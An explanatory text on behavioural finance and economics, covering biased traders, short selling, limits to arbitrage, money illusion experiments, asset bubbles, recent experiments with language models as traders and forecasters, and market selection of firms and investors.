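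If a share is worth 234.5 but eight of the ten traders think it is worth 410, the two rational traders sell their four shares to the other eight, who then own all 20 and still value them at 410 each. The rational traders know the price is wrong, but they can no longer influence it because they have nothing left to sell.

*The effects of biases in probability judgments on market prices* (Moser, Ganguly and Kagel, 1994) had started from the expectation that prices would be harder to correct when biased traders valued an asset most highly. The 2000 experiment by Ganguly and colleagues supports this, but it also included a version without the story about companies and analysts, in which traders drew conclusions from balls in bingo cages. In that version, the bias was weaker and prices followed the highest valuations much less closely. They came closer to the biased value only when most of the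 traders were biased. The mechanism therefore varies in strength between markets, even when the mathematics is the same.

Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt studied how many rational traders a market needs. They used the Monty Hall problem, named after a game-show host. A prize is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three. Yet 70% to 80% of people stay with their first choice.

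Kluger and Wyatt let groups of six people trade two kinds of asset, one of which included the right to switch and was worth twice as much as the other. Fehr and Tyran report that prices were usually about right if at least two of the six traders were rational, but only a quarter of the groups had that many. Camerer, in *The Rationality of Prices and Volume in Experimental Markets*, similarly concluded from earlier experiments that markets often reduce individual errors but do not eliminate them. He also found that errors can affect how much people trade. The endowment effect makes them trade too little, while overrating their own skill makes them trade too much.

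### Selling borrowed shares

The rational traders in the cab experiment could have kept selling if they had been allowed to sell short. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, then later returns a share to the lender and pays the lender whatever the share paid out in the meantime. A rational trader who sold a borrowed share for 410 francs when its correct value was 234.5 would expect to pay the lender 234.5 and keep 175.5. Rational traders could keep doing this until the price fell to 234.5.

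Ganguly and colleagues did not test a version with short selling, so this explanation of the biased prices is likely but not established. An experiment by Lucy Ackert and colleagues supports it, using the kind of asset market in which Vernon Smith had found bubbles. Nine traders started with two shares each and could sell up to five more short. Fehr and Tyran report that short selling made bubbles smaller and less likely and brought the average price very close to the fundamental value.

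A ban on short selling can raise prices even when nobody is biased. Suppose 100 investors estimate the value of a share that is worth $100, and their errors are random with a standard deviation of $20. Only ten shares exist, and each investor can own one. The ten most optimistic investors buy them, and the price has to be high enough to put off the other 90. That price is about $126, though the average estimate is $100. The errors do not cancel because the other 90 can only stay out of the market, so the price is the same whether they think the share is worth $110 or $50.

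Now suppose each investor can either buy one share or sell one borrowed share. At a price of about $97.50, 55 investors want to buy and 45 want to sell short, so the buyers hold the ten original shares plus the 45 sold short. The price is close to the correct value because both optimists and pessimists influence it. *Heterogeneity of Beliefs and Trade in Experimental Asset Markets* traces the general prediction, that prices are higher when nobody can sell short, to a 1977 paper by Edward Miller.

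In this example, a rational investor who knew that short selling was restricted would take winning a share as a sign that her estimate was probably too high. People who fall for the winner's curse fail to make this inference, and self-selection made that error worse in the experiments by Enke and colleagues. If investors do not make the inference, shares in a market without short selling go to the people who overestimate their value most.

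### Why rational traders hold back

Arbitrage means trading against a mispriced asset to profit from the error. In textbooks it carries no risk. If gold costs $2,000 an ounce in one city and $2,010 in another, a trader who can move it for free buys in the first city, sells in the second and immediately makes $10 an ounce. The trade brings the two prices together, and the trader needs no motive other than self-interest. One rational trader with enough money could correct the errors of any number of irrational ones.

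Most opportunities are riskier. Even the short seller in the cab market, who expected to make 175.5 francs, had a 41% chance of losing 90 because the company might succeed and pay 500. If losses worry her, she will sell only a few shares, and the price may stay too high. Fehr and Tyran call the chance that an asset's fundamental value will change "fundamental risk". They also discuss two other problems, both unrelated to the asset itself.

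One of these comes from noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs or on no real information. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues analysed it in 1990. Suppose a share is certain to be worth $100 in the end but costs $80 today because noise traders are pessimistic. There is a 60% chance that in a year the price will be back at $100, and a 40% chance that noise traders will have become more pessimistic and pushed it down to $60. An investor who can wait as long as necessary will make $20, but one who has to sell after a year can expect $84 on average and has a 40% chance of losing a quarter of her money. She may reasonably decide not to buy, even though she knows what the share is worth.

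This affects professional investors because they mostly manage other people's money. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1997 how clients can make the problem worse. Suppose a fund has $80 million from its clients and buys a million of these shares at $80. The price falls to $60. The opportunity is now better, since $60 buys a share that will be worth $100. But the clients see that the fund has lost 25% of their money, and they withdraw half of what is left.

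The fund has to sell 500,000 shares at $60 to pay them $30 million. When the price reaches $100, its other 500,000 shares are worth $50 million. The clients end up with $80 million in all, so they have made nothing, even though the fund was right from the start. If they had waited, they would have made $20 million. The fund was also selling when a rational trader with spare money would have bought, and its sales may have pushed the price down further.

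Even sensible clients may withdraw their money after a loss, because they cannot easily tell whether the fund's manager is unlucky or incompetent. A manager who expects them to leave after a bad year will avoid trades that could produce one, including some that would be very profitable in the long run. So arbitrage may be weakest when prices are furthest from fundamental value, because that is when the people who bet on a correction have lost the most.

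The remaining problem is timing. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier pointed out in 2003 that traders notice a mispricing at different times and it may take several of them to correct it. A trader who notices early doesn't know when the others will join in. If she trades immediately, she may have to hold a losing position for months.

### How far a flow of money moves prices

If arbitrage worked as it does in textbooks, an investor who bought shares for no good reason would barely affect their price, because better-informed people would sell to him. Economists can therefore learn how strong arbitrage is by measuring how much prices move when money flows into the market. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that an extra $1 invested in the American stock market raises its total value by about $5.

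A simple example shows how an effect this large could arise. Suppose one fund owns every share in a country and must keep 80% of its money in shares. It has $80 billion in shares and $20 billion in cash. Savers then give it another $1 billion. The fund tries to spend $0.8 billion of this on shares, but nobody else has any to sell. The price rises until the fund's shares are again worth four times its cash, which is now $21 billion. The shares are then worth $84 billion. Their value has risen by $4 billion, or $5 for every $1 the fund tried to spend.

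The companies may be no more profitable than before. The price rose because the fund's rules, not its opinion of the shares, determined how much it wanted to own. Real markets have many other investors, and some can sell when shares become expensive. But pension funds and index funds often follow fixed rules too, and Gabaix and Koijen's estimate suggests that investors who are free to respond do so only weakly.

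Such an estimate is hard to make because good news about companies can attract money and raise prices at the same time. To address this, Gabaix and Koijen tried to isolate purchases that were specific to certain groups of investors and that general news could not explain. If their figure is about right, savers who put $10 billion into shares because of a shared mistake would raise the value of the market by about $50 billion.

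## Imitation and opposition: when a few errors spread and when they are offset

When most traders in the cab experiment undervalued a share, the rational traders could profit by buying it, and their purchases moved the price towards the share's correct value. But people do not always benefit from opposing others' mistakes. For example, a driver who thinks her country chose the wrong side of the road should still drive on that side.

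Economists call actions strategic complements if each person gains by doing more when others do more, and strategic substitutes if each person gains by doing less when others do more. Fehr and Tyran illustrate this with competing firms. A firm often does best to cut its prices when rivals cut theirs, so prices are complements. It typically does best to produce less when rivals produce more, so quantities are substitutes.

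### Responding to a stubborn minority

Suppose ten cafés on a street sell similar lunches. Each makes the most profit by charging $2.50 plus three quarters of the average price on the street. If all ten are rational, each charges $10, because 2.5 + 0.75 × 10 = 10. Now suppose ten growers supply a town with tomatoes. Each makes the most profit by growing 17.5 tons minus three quarters of the average crop, so if all ten are rational, each grows 10 tons.

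Now two of the cafés insist on charging $20, and two of the growers insist on growing 20 tons.

| | Average café price | Average crop |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are rational | $10.00 | 10.00 tons |
| Two choose 20 and the others stay at 10 | $12.00 | 12.00 tons |
| Two choose 20 and the others respond | $15.00 | 11.25 tons |

The two stubborn cafés raise the average price by $2. The other eight raise their prices by three quarters of that, or $1.50, in response, which adds another $1.20 to the average. This gives them a reason to raise their prices again, and the average eventually rises by 2 + 1.2 + 0.72 + … = $5. Among the growers, each round of responses partly reverses the one before, so the average crop rises by only 2 − 1.2 + 0.72 − … = 1.25 tons.

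The stubborn cafés make up a fifth of the street but move the average price halfway from $10 to $20. The stubborn growers move the average crop only an eighth of the way. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, proved a general version of the café result. In economies where some people form expectations well and others naively, the naive people have a disproportionate effect under complementarity.

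Even when people's errors cancel out, they may still change the equilibrium. In *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989) found that an economy where beliefs are right only on average typically reaches a different equilibrium from one where each person's beliefs are right. This counts against the argument, often made by supporters of rational expectations, that beliefs need to be right only on average.

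Complementarity also reduces what people lose from their own mistakes. After everyone has responded, a café's best price is $13.75, so a stubborn café charges $6.25 too much. A grower's best crop is about 9.1 tons, so a stubborn grower produces about 10.9 tons too much. If losses grow with the square of the error, at the same rate for both, the grower loses about three times as much as the café. Fehr and Tyran infer that people who respond to the cost of their mistakes will make more of them when actions are complements.

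### When every price should fall by two thirds

Fehr and Tyran tested these ideas with money illusion, in which people confuse nominal values (amounts of money) with real values (what the money can buy). They cite a survey about two graduates. Ann got a 2% pay rise in a year without inflation, and Barbara got 5% in a year with 4% inflation. Ann gained more in real terms, but 64% of respondents thought Barbara was happier.

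People also expect money illusion in others. In a Swedish survey, 95% of personnel managers thought their workers would find a 5% pay cut unacceptable when there was no inflation. Only half thought the same of a 5% raise with 10% inflation, which cuts real pay by almost as much.

*Does Money Illusion Matter?* (Fehr and Tyran, 2000) describes the experiment, in which groups of four students at the University of Zurich acted as firms. In each of 40 periods, every student chose a price from 1 to 30 and predicted the average price of the other three. A table showed the student's payoff for every combination of their own price and the others' average price. Prices were complements, so a student who expected the others to charge more usually did best to charge more too.

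Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds. They announced the cut, handed out new tables and gave the students time to study them. The average equilibrium price fell from 18 to 6, but real payoffs in equilibrium stayed the same.

Some groups saw their payoffs in real terms. Others saw nominal payoffs, which were the real payoffs multiplied by the average price of the other three firms. Either way, a student could find the best price for a given prediction by looking for the largest number in one column. But the nominal tables had larger numbers where all prices were high. For one type of firm, the equilibrium payoff fell from 600 points to 200 after the cut, though both were worth 40 in real terms. Someone who overlooked this might think all the firms would do better by keeping prices high.

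To measure how many people made that mistake themselves, Fehr and Tyran had other students play against three computers that always chose their best prices. The students knew exactly how the computers would respond, so they had no reason to worry about anyone else's confusion. The table shows the first period after the cut.

| Opponents | Payoffs shown | Average price above equilibrium | Students choosing their equilibrium price |
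|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Real | 0 | 100% |
| Computers | Nominal | 2.0 | 80% |
| People | Real | 3.1 | 35% |
| People | Nominal | 7.1 | 11.5% |

Even with payoffs shown in real terms, students who played against people had trouble coordinating on the new price, but the average price came close to equilibrium within about two periods. With payoffs shown in nominal terms, this took twelve periods. How payoffs were shown mattered much more when the opponents were people. In the second period after the cut, showing nominal payoffs raised the average price by 0.4 against computers and by 5.2 against people.

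Most of the students who kept their prices high were responding sensibly to what they expected the others to do. In the groups with human opponents and nominal payoffs, 80% of choices in the first ten periods after the cut were exactly the best response to those expectations. In a questionnaire, 55% of these students agreed at least weakly that they had expected others to mistake high nominal payoffs for high real ones. A few confused people, or just the suspicion that some people were confused, gave the others a good reason to charge too much.

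Fehr and Tyran later put the students' loss at about half their income while prices were out of equilibrium. Judging by the original figures, the loss was that large only at the start. These groups lost 65% of their potential income in the first period after the cut, but 26% over the first ten periods. Groups that saw real payoffs lost about 14% over the same ten periods.

If people keep prices high because they like large nominal payoffs, they should be quicker to raise prices than to cut them. Fehr and Tyran tested this by raising the equilibrium price from 12.5 to 25. When payoffs were shown in nominal terms, the average price differed significantly from equilibrium for only three periods, compared with twelve after the cut. When payoffs were shown in real terms, the direction of the change made almost no difference.

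### One rational player in four

Fehr and Tyran then compared complements with substitutes in a similar pricing game. They calculated how long a group of four should take to adjust to a cut in the money supply if some players are "adaptive", meaning that they expect last period's average price to continue. A rational player correctly foresees what the adaptive players will do.

| Group | Complements | Substitutes |
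|---|---|---|
| Four adaptive players | 12 periods | 12 periods |
| Three adaptive players, one rational | 11 periods | 2 periods |
| Four rational players | Immediate | Immediate |

Under complementarity, the rational player knows the others will charge too much, and her best response is to stay close to their prices, so she shortens the group's adjustment by only one period. Under substitutability, her best response is to cut her price below the new equilibrium. Her low price pulls the average price down sharply, and the adaptive players, who base their expectations on that average, come much closer to equilibrium in the next period.

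In the experiment, groups adjusted almost immediately when prices were substitutes. About 70% of the players went straight to the new equilibrium price, more than the calculation can explain. If the other three players had been adaptive, a rational player should have gone past that price. The players seem to have become more rational and to have expected others to be more rational too, perhaps because errors cost more in this version. Fehr and Tyran (2008) reported in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* that price expectations were flexible and forward-looking with substitutes but slow to change with complements.

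Some of this difference may have come from the payoff tables. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) reports new experiments in which changing which numbers in the tables stood out reduced the difference in initial adjustment between complements and substitutes by 59%. The remaining difference seemed to arise because players thought fewer prices were worth considering when prices were substitutes. The original experiments therefore probably overstate the effect of the strategic environment, though its direction was correct.

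Laboratory groups also have an advantage over real markets because the same people face the same conditions for many periods. In *Limited rationality and the strategic environment*, Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2017) occasionally changed the payoffs and regularly brought in inexperienced players. They found that these changes can slow the approach to equilibrium considerably and may even prevent players from ever reaching it.

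### Stuck in the wrong equilibrium

The pricing games above had only one equilibrium. Fehr and Tyran also designed a game with two stable equilibria. One had low prices, low nominal payoffs and the highest real payoffs for everyone. The other had high prices and high nominal payoffs, but lower real payoffs.

Groups that saw real payoffs quickly reached the better equilibrium, while groups that saw nominal payoffs slowly moved to the worse one and stayed there. But nearly everyone who played with nominal payoffs against rational computers eventually found the better equilibrium, so most people could see through the illusion.

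Several players in the human groups tried to lead the others to the better equilibrium by charging very low prices for several periods. But a firm that charges a low price while everyone else charges a high one earns little, so these players eventually gave up. The confused players may never have found out that they were confused, because everyone around them charged high prices, and while that continued, a high price was the best choice.

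So under complementarity, a temporary error can have permanent effects, even after people have learned to choose well. Self-interest does not help here, because no individual can gain by being the only one to leave the worse equilibrium.

### Cheap mistakes with expensive effects

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen (1985) showed that errors can also matter simply because a mistake that barely hurts the person who makes it can hurt other people much more. Their argument relies on a person's payoff curve being flat at its peak, so a small departure from the best choice reduces the payoff very little.

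Suppose a firm's profit at price p is Π(p), and p\* is its best price. If the firm misses p\* by a small amount e, its profit is approximately

Π(p\* + e) ≈ Π(p\*) + Π′(p\*)·e + ½Π″(p\*)·e².

At the best price, the slope Π′(p\*) is zero, so the middle term disappears. Π″(p\*) is negative, so the firm loses about ½|Π″(p\*)|·e². Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Economists call such a loss second-order.

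Customers' gains from trade, G(p), also depend on the firm's price, but the firm did not choose p\* to maximise them, so G′(p\*) is usually not zero. An error of e changes these gains by about G′(p\*)·e, which is proportional to the error. When e is small enough, this change is much larger than the firm's loss.

The seller with one jar of honey does not know the buyer's value. Her expected profit from asking for *a* dollars is *a*(1 − *a*/10), so her best ask is $5. If her ask is off by *e* dollars, she loses *e*²/10 dollars on average. The buyer's expected gain is (10 − *a*)²/20, which near $5 falls by about 50 cents for every dollar she adds.

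| Ask | Seller's expected loss | Buyer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | 0.1 cents | 5 cents |
| $5.50 | 2.5 cents | 24 cents |
| $6.00 | 10 cents | 45 cents |

An ask of $5.10 costs the buyer about 50 times as much as it costs the seller, who would hardly notice her mistake. Asking too little helps the buyer. If the seller asks for $4.50, she again loses 2.5 cents, but the buyer gains 26 cents.

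A small error has a first-order effect on the combined surplus of buyer and seller only because the seller's most profitable price was already too high to maximise that surplus. In a market that maximised total surplus, a small error would reduce it by only a second-order amount. Akerlof and Yellen's argument therefore applies to economies that are already inefficient, for example because firms have some power over their prices.

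They used it to explain how a change in the money supply could affect output. If the money supply falls by 5% and some firms leave their prices unchanged, each loses profits roughly in proportion to the square of 5%, which is 0.25%, but total output can fall roughly in proportion to the 5%. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* describes such behaviour as rational "to first order". It also mentions Gregory Mankiw's finding about menu costs, the costs of changing a price. Even a fully rational monopolist may leave its price alone to avoid a small menu cost, and society may lose a good deal more than the firm saves.

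Whether small errors have large effects depends on the model. In *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model*, Bomfim and Diebold (1996) started from an economy where monetary policy would not affect output if people had rational expectations. Small departures from rational expectations changed this result only slightly. When they added complementarity, the same departures had much larger effects.

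### Buying to sell to someone else

Shares in the cab market made only one payment, but most real shares last for many years, so a buyer also cares what someone else will pay for them later. If she expects irrational traders to push the price of an overpriced share up further, she can profit by buying it now and selling before the price falls. Her purchase then adds to the error, as the rational cafés' price rises did.

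This may explain the bubbles that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported in 1988. Their participants traded an asset for 15 periods, and the experimenters told everyone the expected value of its remaining payments. In some periods, the price was higher than the largest amount the asset could still pay.

Suppose an asset pays $1 per period on average and never more than $2. With five periods left, it is worth $5 and cannot pay more than $10. A trader who buys it for $11 will lose money if she keeps it. Either she has not understood this, or she expects to sell it for more. Fehr and Tyran cite later experiments by Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott, which found that these markets often contain irrational traders, so a rational trader who hopes to sell to one may be right.

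These bubbles are as common among professional stock traders as among students, but experience in the same market prevents them. They disappear when the same group goes through the experiment for the third time, or when at least a third of the traders have already been through two crashes. Investors outside the laboratory rarely get to repeat a boom under identical conditions, and they don't know the true value of a share for certain.

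Some investors have knowingly held overpriced shares in real booms. In a survey covering the last two years of the boom that ended in 2000, half of the American investors thought the stock market was overvalued, but only a quarter of those expected it to fall. During the bubble of 1720, Hoare's Bank in London knew that South Sea Company shares were overpriced and could have bet against them. It bought shares instead, sold them in time, and earned more in two years than in the previous twenty.

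### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Cars Hommes and colleagues created an even purer case of complementarity in experiments published in 2008. Six people advised imaginary pension funds by forecasting the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset paid 3 guilders per period on average, and money in the bank earned 5% interest. Nobody traded. Instead, a computer calculated each period's price from the six forecasts of the next one:

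price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

The fundamental value was 3/0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, and the forecasts are right. If everyone always forecasts 100, the price is 103/1.05 = 98.1. The asset then sells for far more than it is worth, but the forecasts are wrong by only 1.9. The experimenters paid people for accuracy, and this error would reduce their pay by about 7% of the maximum reward. A lone forecaster who said 60 while the other five said 100 would be wrong by about 32 and earn nothing.

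Participants knew the average payment and the interest rate, so they could have calculated the fundamental value, but they did not know the formula for the price. In five of the six groups, the price rose above 300 and stayed there for at least three periods. Across all six groups, the average peak was about 13 times the fundamental value.

In theory, perfectly rational people could also produce a bubble in this market if the part of the price above 60 grew by exactly 5% per period, because each forecast would then be correct. But most of the human bubbles grew faster than that, which suggests that people were extrapolating recent price rises.

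### Language models that know what a share is worth

Researchers have since replaced the people in both kinds of experiment with language models, and have reached quite different conclusions. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran a trading experiment similar to Smith's with six commercial models. Twenty copies of the same model traded an asset for 30 periods. Each period, the asset paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, while cash earned 5% interest. After the last period, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 divided by the 5% interest rate is also 14, so the fundamental value stayed at 14 throughout.

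The table shows how far the price typically was from 14, measured as the square root of the average squared error. The last row uses the average price across 19 markets with human traders.

| Traders | Typical error | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
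| Mistral Large 24.11 | 2.4 | Rose a little, then fell below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Rose and crashed |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| People | 20.7 | Rose far above 14 and crashed |

Henning and colleagues concluded that language models generally trade much more rationally than people, though this was less true of GPT-3.5 and Grok-2. They warned against using the models as substitutes for human participants.

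### Fifteen models in a forecasting market

In April 2026, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, including Hommes, published *Machine Spirits*, which repeated the forecasting experiment with 15 language models. They first ran markets in which all six forecasters used the same model.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| A bubble in every run | o3 and o3-mini (OpenAI), Qwen3-14B (Alibaba), OLMo 3 7B Think (Ai2) |
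| A bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) |
| Prices at or very near 60 | GPT-5 mini (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) |
| No bubbles, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini (OpenAI), Gemma 3 27B (Google), Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba), OLMo 3 7B Instruct (Ai2), R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (DeepSeek) |

Greater ability did not always make prices more stable. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model needs some sophistication to produce a bubble, because it has to detect that price rises are accelerating and project them forward. Consistent with this, Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its ability to reason before answering. They suggest that a more capable model calculates that the asset is worth 60 and forecasts that price instead of continuing the trend.

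Some models may have learned about the original experiment from their training data. When shown its instructions, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 could identify the experiment and its main result, though none could report how high the human bubbles had risen. Qwen3-14B, whose bubbles were among the most similar to human ones, showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

The two studies probably disagree partly because their markets differ. Henning and colleagues told their traders that each share would pay 14 at the end, and warned them about paying more. The forecasting market had no final payment, so the models had to calculate the fundamental value themselves. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can also sell it, which pushes the price down. In the forecasting market, a model that knew the price was too high could earn more only by predicting that it would stay too high.

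The instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because people given much the same instructions in Henning's experiment still produced large bubbles. The models may have paid more attention to the stated value. No model took part in both studies, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the markets.

### Copying a bubble for profit

Results became less predictable when different models shared a market. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of their six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third had a clear bubble, smaller than those people typically produce.

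Saxena and colleagues ran a mixed market 50 times, with one copy each of Qwen3-14B, OLMo 3 7B Think, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Only the first two produce bubbles on their own, but about half of the runs had a bubble. Some bubbles appeared only after 25 fairly calm periods. Prices rose higher than they could have if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini had kept forecasting 60, so at least one of them must have changed its forecasts.

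The researchers put each of the two more advanced models in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B to see how it would adapt. Both started by forecasting 60, earned little and began to follow the trend. This was sensible, since 60 is a bad forecast when five others are driving the price up. The table compares these markets with one of six copies of Qwen3-14B. The maximum reward was 1,300 per period.

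| Sixth forecaster | Its average reward | Average reward of the other five | Periods for a bubble to reach its peak | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

GPT-5 mini changed its method gradually and at first averaged the trend with the fundamental value. This slowed the bubbles, but the model earned less than the others in its market. Gemini 3 Flash based its forecasts on its estimate of how the other models were making theirs. It earned more than they did, and bubbles rose and collapsed faster when it was in the market.

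Gemini 3 Flash had an unfair advantage, because it sometimes mentioned the price formula, which was not in the instructions. But it had an incentive to follow the trend with or without the formula, because it earned more the better it predicted the others' errors. Each of its forecasts also made up about a sixth of the average that set the next price.

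## Selection: whether markets remove those who decide badly

In the forecasting markets, anyone who predicted badly earned less but could carry on until the end. In most real markets, people who lose money have less to trade with next time, and a firm that keeps losing money has to close. Economists call this market selection. If it works well enough, competent people could end up controlling most of a market even if few participants were competent at the start.

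### Survival by luck

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) began by arguing that a firm cannot follow the advice to "maximise your profit". Each plan could lead to a range of profits, and the ranges overlap, so no one can know in advance which plan will turn out best. One plan may also offer a higher average profit but a larger possible loss.

He therefore looked at results instead of intentions. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning they used. He wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," because a firm only has to be better than its actual rivals, not as good as possible.

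In Armen Alchian's most extreme example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travel will continue, because everyone on the other roads will run out of fuel. If the stations move to a different road, the traffic moves there too, even though no traveller has changed course.

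For a more realistic case, suppose wages rise and every employer says truthfully that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used more machines and fewer workers now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. Selection can thus produce an orderly response among firms even if nobody deliberately responds, as the budget limit did among Becker's random shoppers.

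Long survival is therefore weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

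Real firms do try to make money, and he expected them to do so largely by copying what successful firms have in common, such as a customary markup. Copying makes sense when nobody knows exactly why a firm succeeded, and a firm that copies badly may stumble on an improvement. He had less faith in trial and error. A firm can learn from a change only if it can tell whether the change helped, which is difficult when demand and costs are changing too. A firm that makes small improvements can also get stuck, like a short-sighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock when a higher one is a jump away.

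Friedrich Hayek, an economist of the Austrian school like Kirzner, argued in the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979) that competition leads people to act rationally and does not require them to do so beforehand. A few people who reason better than the rest find cheaper methods or better products, and the others have to imitate them or lose their customers. People who have never faced competition have less reason to learn.

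Hayek's claim is most plausible where success is easy to see and explain. A baker, for example, can watch a rival's queue and taste their bread. But trading did not teach most people in the cab experiment to use the base rate. And if a firm succeeded by luck, its imitators will copy habits that had nothing to do with its success.

### Do survivors act as if they maximised profit?

In 1953 Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion from selection, that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. Firms may act out of habit or by chance, he argued, but those that happen to act like well-informed profit maximisers will prosper and grow. The others will shrink unless outsiders keep putting money into them.

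*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes Alchian's version as much milder, because he expected survivors to be relatively good but not necessarily optimal. Suppose one bakery can make a loaf for $3 and another for $2.50, while a method nobody has tried would cost $2. Competition may remove the first bakery, but it cannot select the untried method. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim Alchian's 1950 paper as support.

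Sidney Winter tested Friedman's argument in his 1964 doctoral thesis, using simple models of an industry. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Winter's objections concern growth, entry and changing conditions.

Selection works only if profitable firms grow. If the owner of the best bakery in town spends her profits on holidays instead of opening a second shop, worse bakeries can keep their customers.

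New businesses can undo the improvement that comes from bad ones going bankrupt. If a fifth of a city's restaurants fail every year, and people with no better judgment than the failed owners open new ones in their place, the average restaurant may never improve much.

Changing conditions cause a deeper problem, because selection acts on what firms do, not on what they would do in other circumstances. Suppose a shop always adds 50% to its costs, so an item that costs it $10 sells for $15. This happens to be the most profitable price, and the shop does well. Then a rival closes, and the most profitable price rises to $20. An economist who assumes that the shop maximises profit will predict a higher price, but the shop will keep charging $15. Economists mostly use the assumption to predict how firms will respond to such changes, and a firm's success under the old conditions does not guarantee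 that these predictions will be correct.

*Competition and Selection* (Winter, 2008) treats the claim that a firm must maximise profit to survive as shorthand for a group of theorems that need strong assumptions. Selection may also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition took a very long time to approach a steady state and weaker types of organisation that gained an early foothold often kept it. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the best results increasingly come from luck, and selection can even work against the most skilled firms.

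### Good firms, unstable markets

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) split Friedman's argument into two claims: that competition removes firms that do not maximise profit, and that the market will then behave as equilibrium theory predicts. They tested both in a model where firms can buy inputs only with retained earnings.

The first claim held under reasonable conditions. If two owners are equally patient, a firm that maximises profit drives out one that consistently earns a lower return. If their patience differs, survival depends on the return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, the weight she gives to next year compared with this year. Suppose one firm turns each dollar into $1.10 and its owner has a discount factor of 0.95, while another turns each dollar into $1.08 and its owner has a discount factor of 0.98. The products are 1.045 and 1.058.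 If these returns persist, the less profitable firm wins because its owner takes less money out of it.

The second claim failed. When a type of firm prospers, it expands, and its output lowers the price of what it sells, so another type becomes more profitable. If prices respond strongly enough to output, the industry can cycle or fluctuate chaotically without reaching an equilibrium. Every surviving firm then maximises profit, but the outcome is not Pareto efficient, and in one example the economy produces less than it could.

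Blume and Easley found that the argument for selection is even weaker when it relies on outside investors moving money to the best firms than when it relies on retained earnings. If all investors have accurate expectations, bad firms never get any money, so there are none for the market to remove. If investors disagree, those with mistaken expectations may grow richer and keep bad firms in business indefinitely. Blume and Easley sided with the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who had said that anyone who believes in profit maximisation because of selection should build a theory of selection instead.

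### Two traders and the weather

Whether a bad firm survives may therefore depend on whether bad investors do. In the basic model of selection among investors, each period is either rainy or dry, and the chance of rain is always 60%. Traders can buy rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it does not. There are 100 tickets of each kind.

Mira and Jonas start with $50 each. In every period they reinvest everything, dividing it between rain and dry tickets in proportion to their beliefs. Mira correctly believes the chance of rain is 60%, so she spends $30 on rain tickets and $20 on dry ones. Jonas believes it is 50% and spends $25 on each. Together they spend $55 on rain tickets and $45 on dry ones, so a rain ticket costs 55 cents and a dry ticket costs 45 cents.

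| | Mira's wealth | Jonas's wealth | Jonas's wealth divided by Mira's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50.00 | $50.00 | 1.00 |
| After one rainy period | $54.55 | $45.45 | 0.83 |
| After one dry period | $44.44 | $55.56 | 1.25 |

The ratio in the last column changes by the same factor in every later period, 0.5/0.6 if it rains and 0.5/0.4 if it does not. Because these factors multiply, the natural way to average them is through their logarithms:

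0.6 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.0201.

Jonas's wealth relative to Mira's therefore shrinks by about 2% per period on average and typically halves in about 34 periods. The number 0.0201 is the relative entropy of his belief, which measures how far the belief is from the truth. The price of a rain ticket is the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth, so as Jonas's share of the wealth shrinks, the price moves from 55 cents towards the correct 60.

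Luck can hide the difference for a long time. After 34 periods, Jonas still has about a 25% chance of being richer than Mira. After 340 periods, his chance is about 3%. If a period is a year, a market may take generations to separate them.

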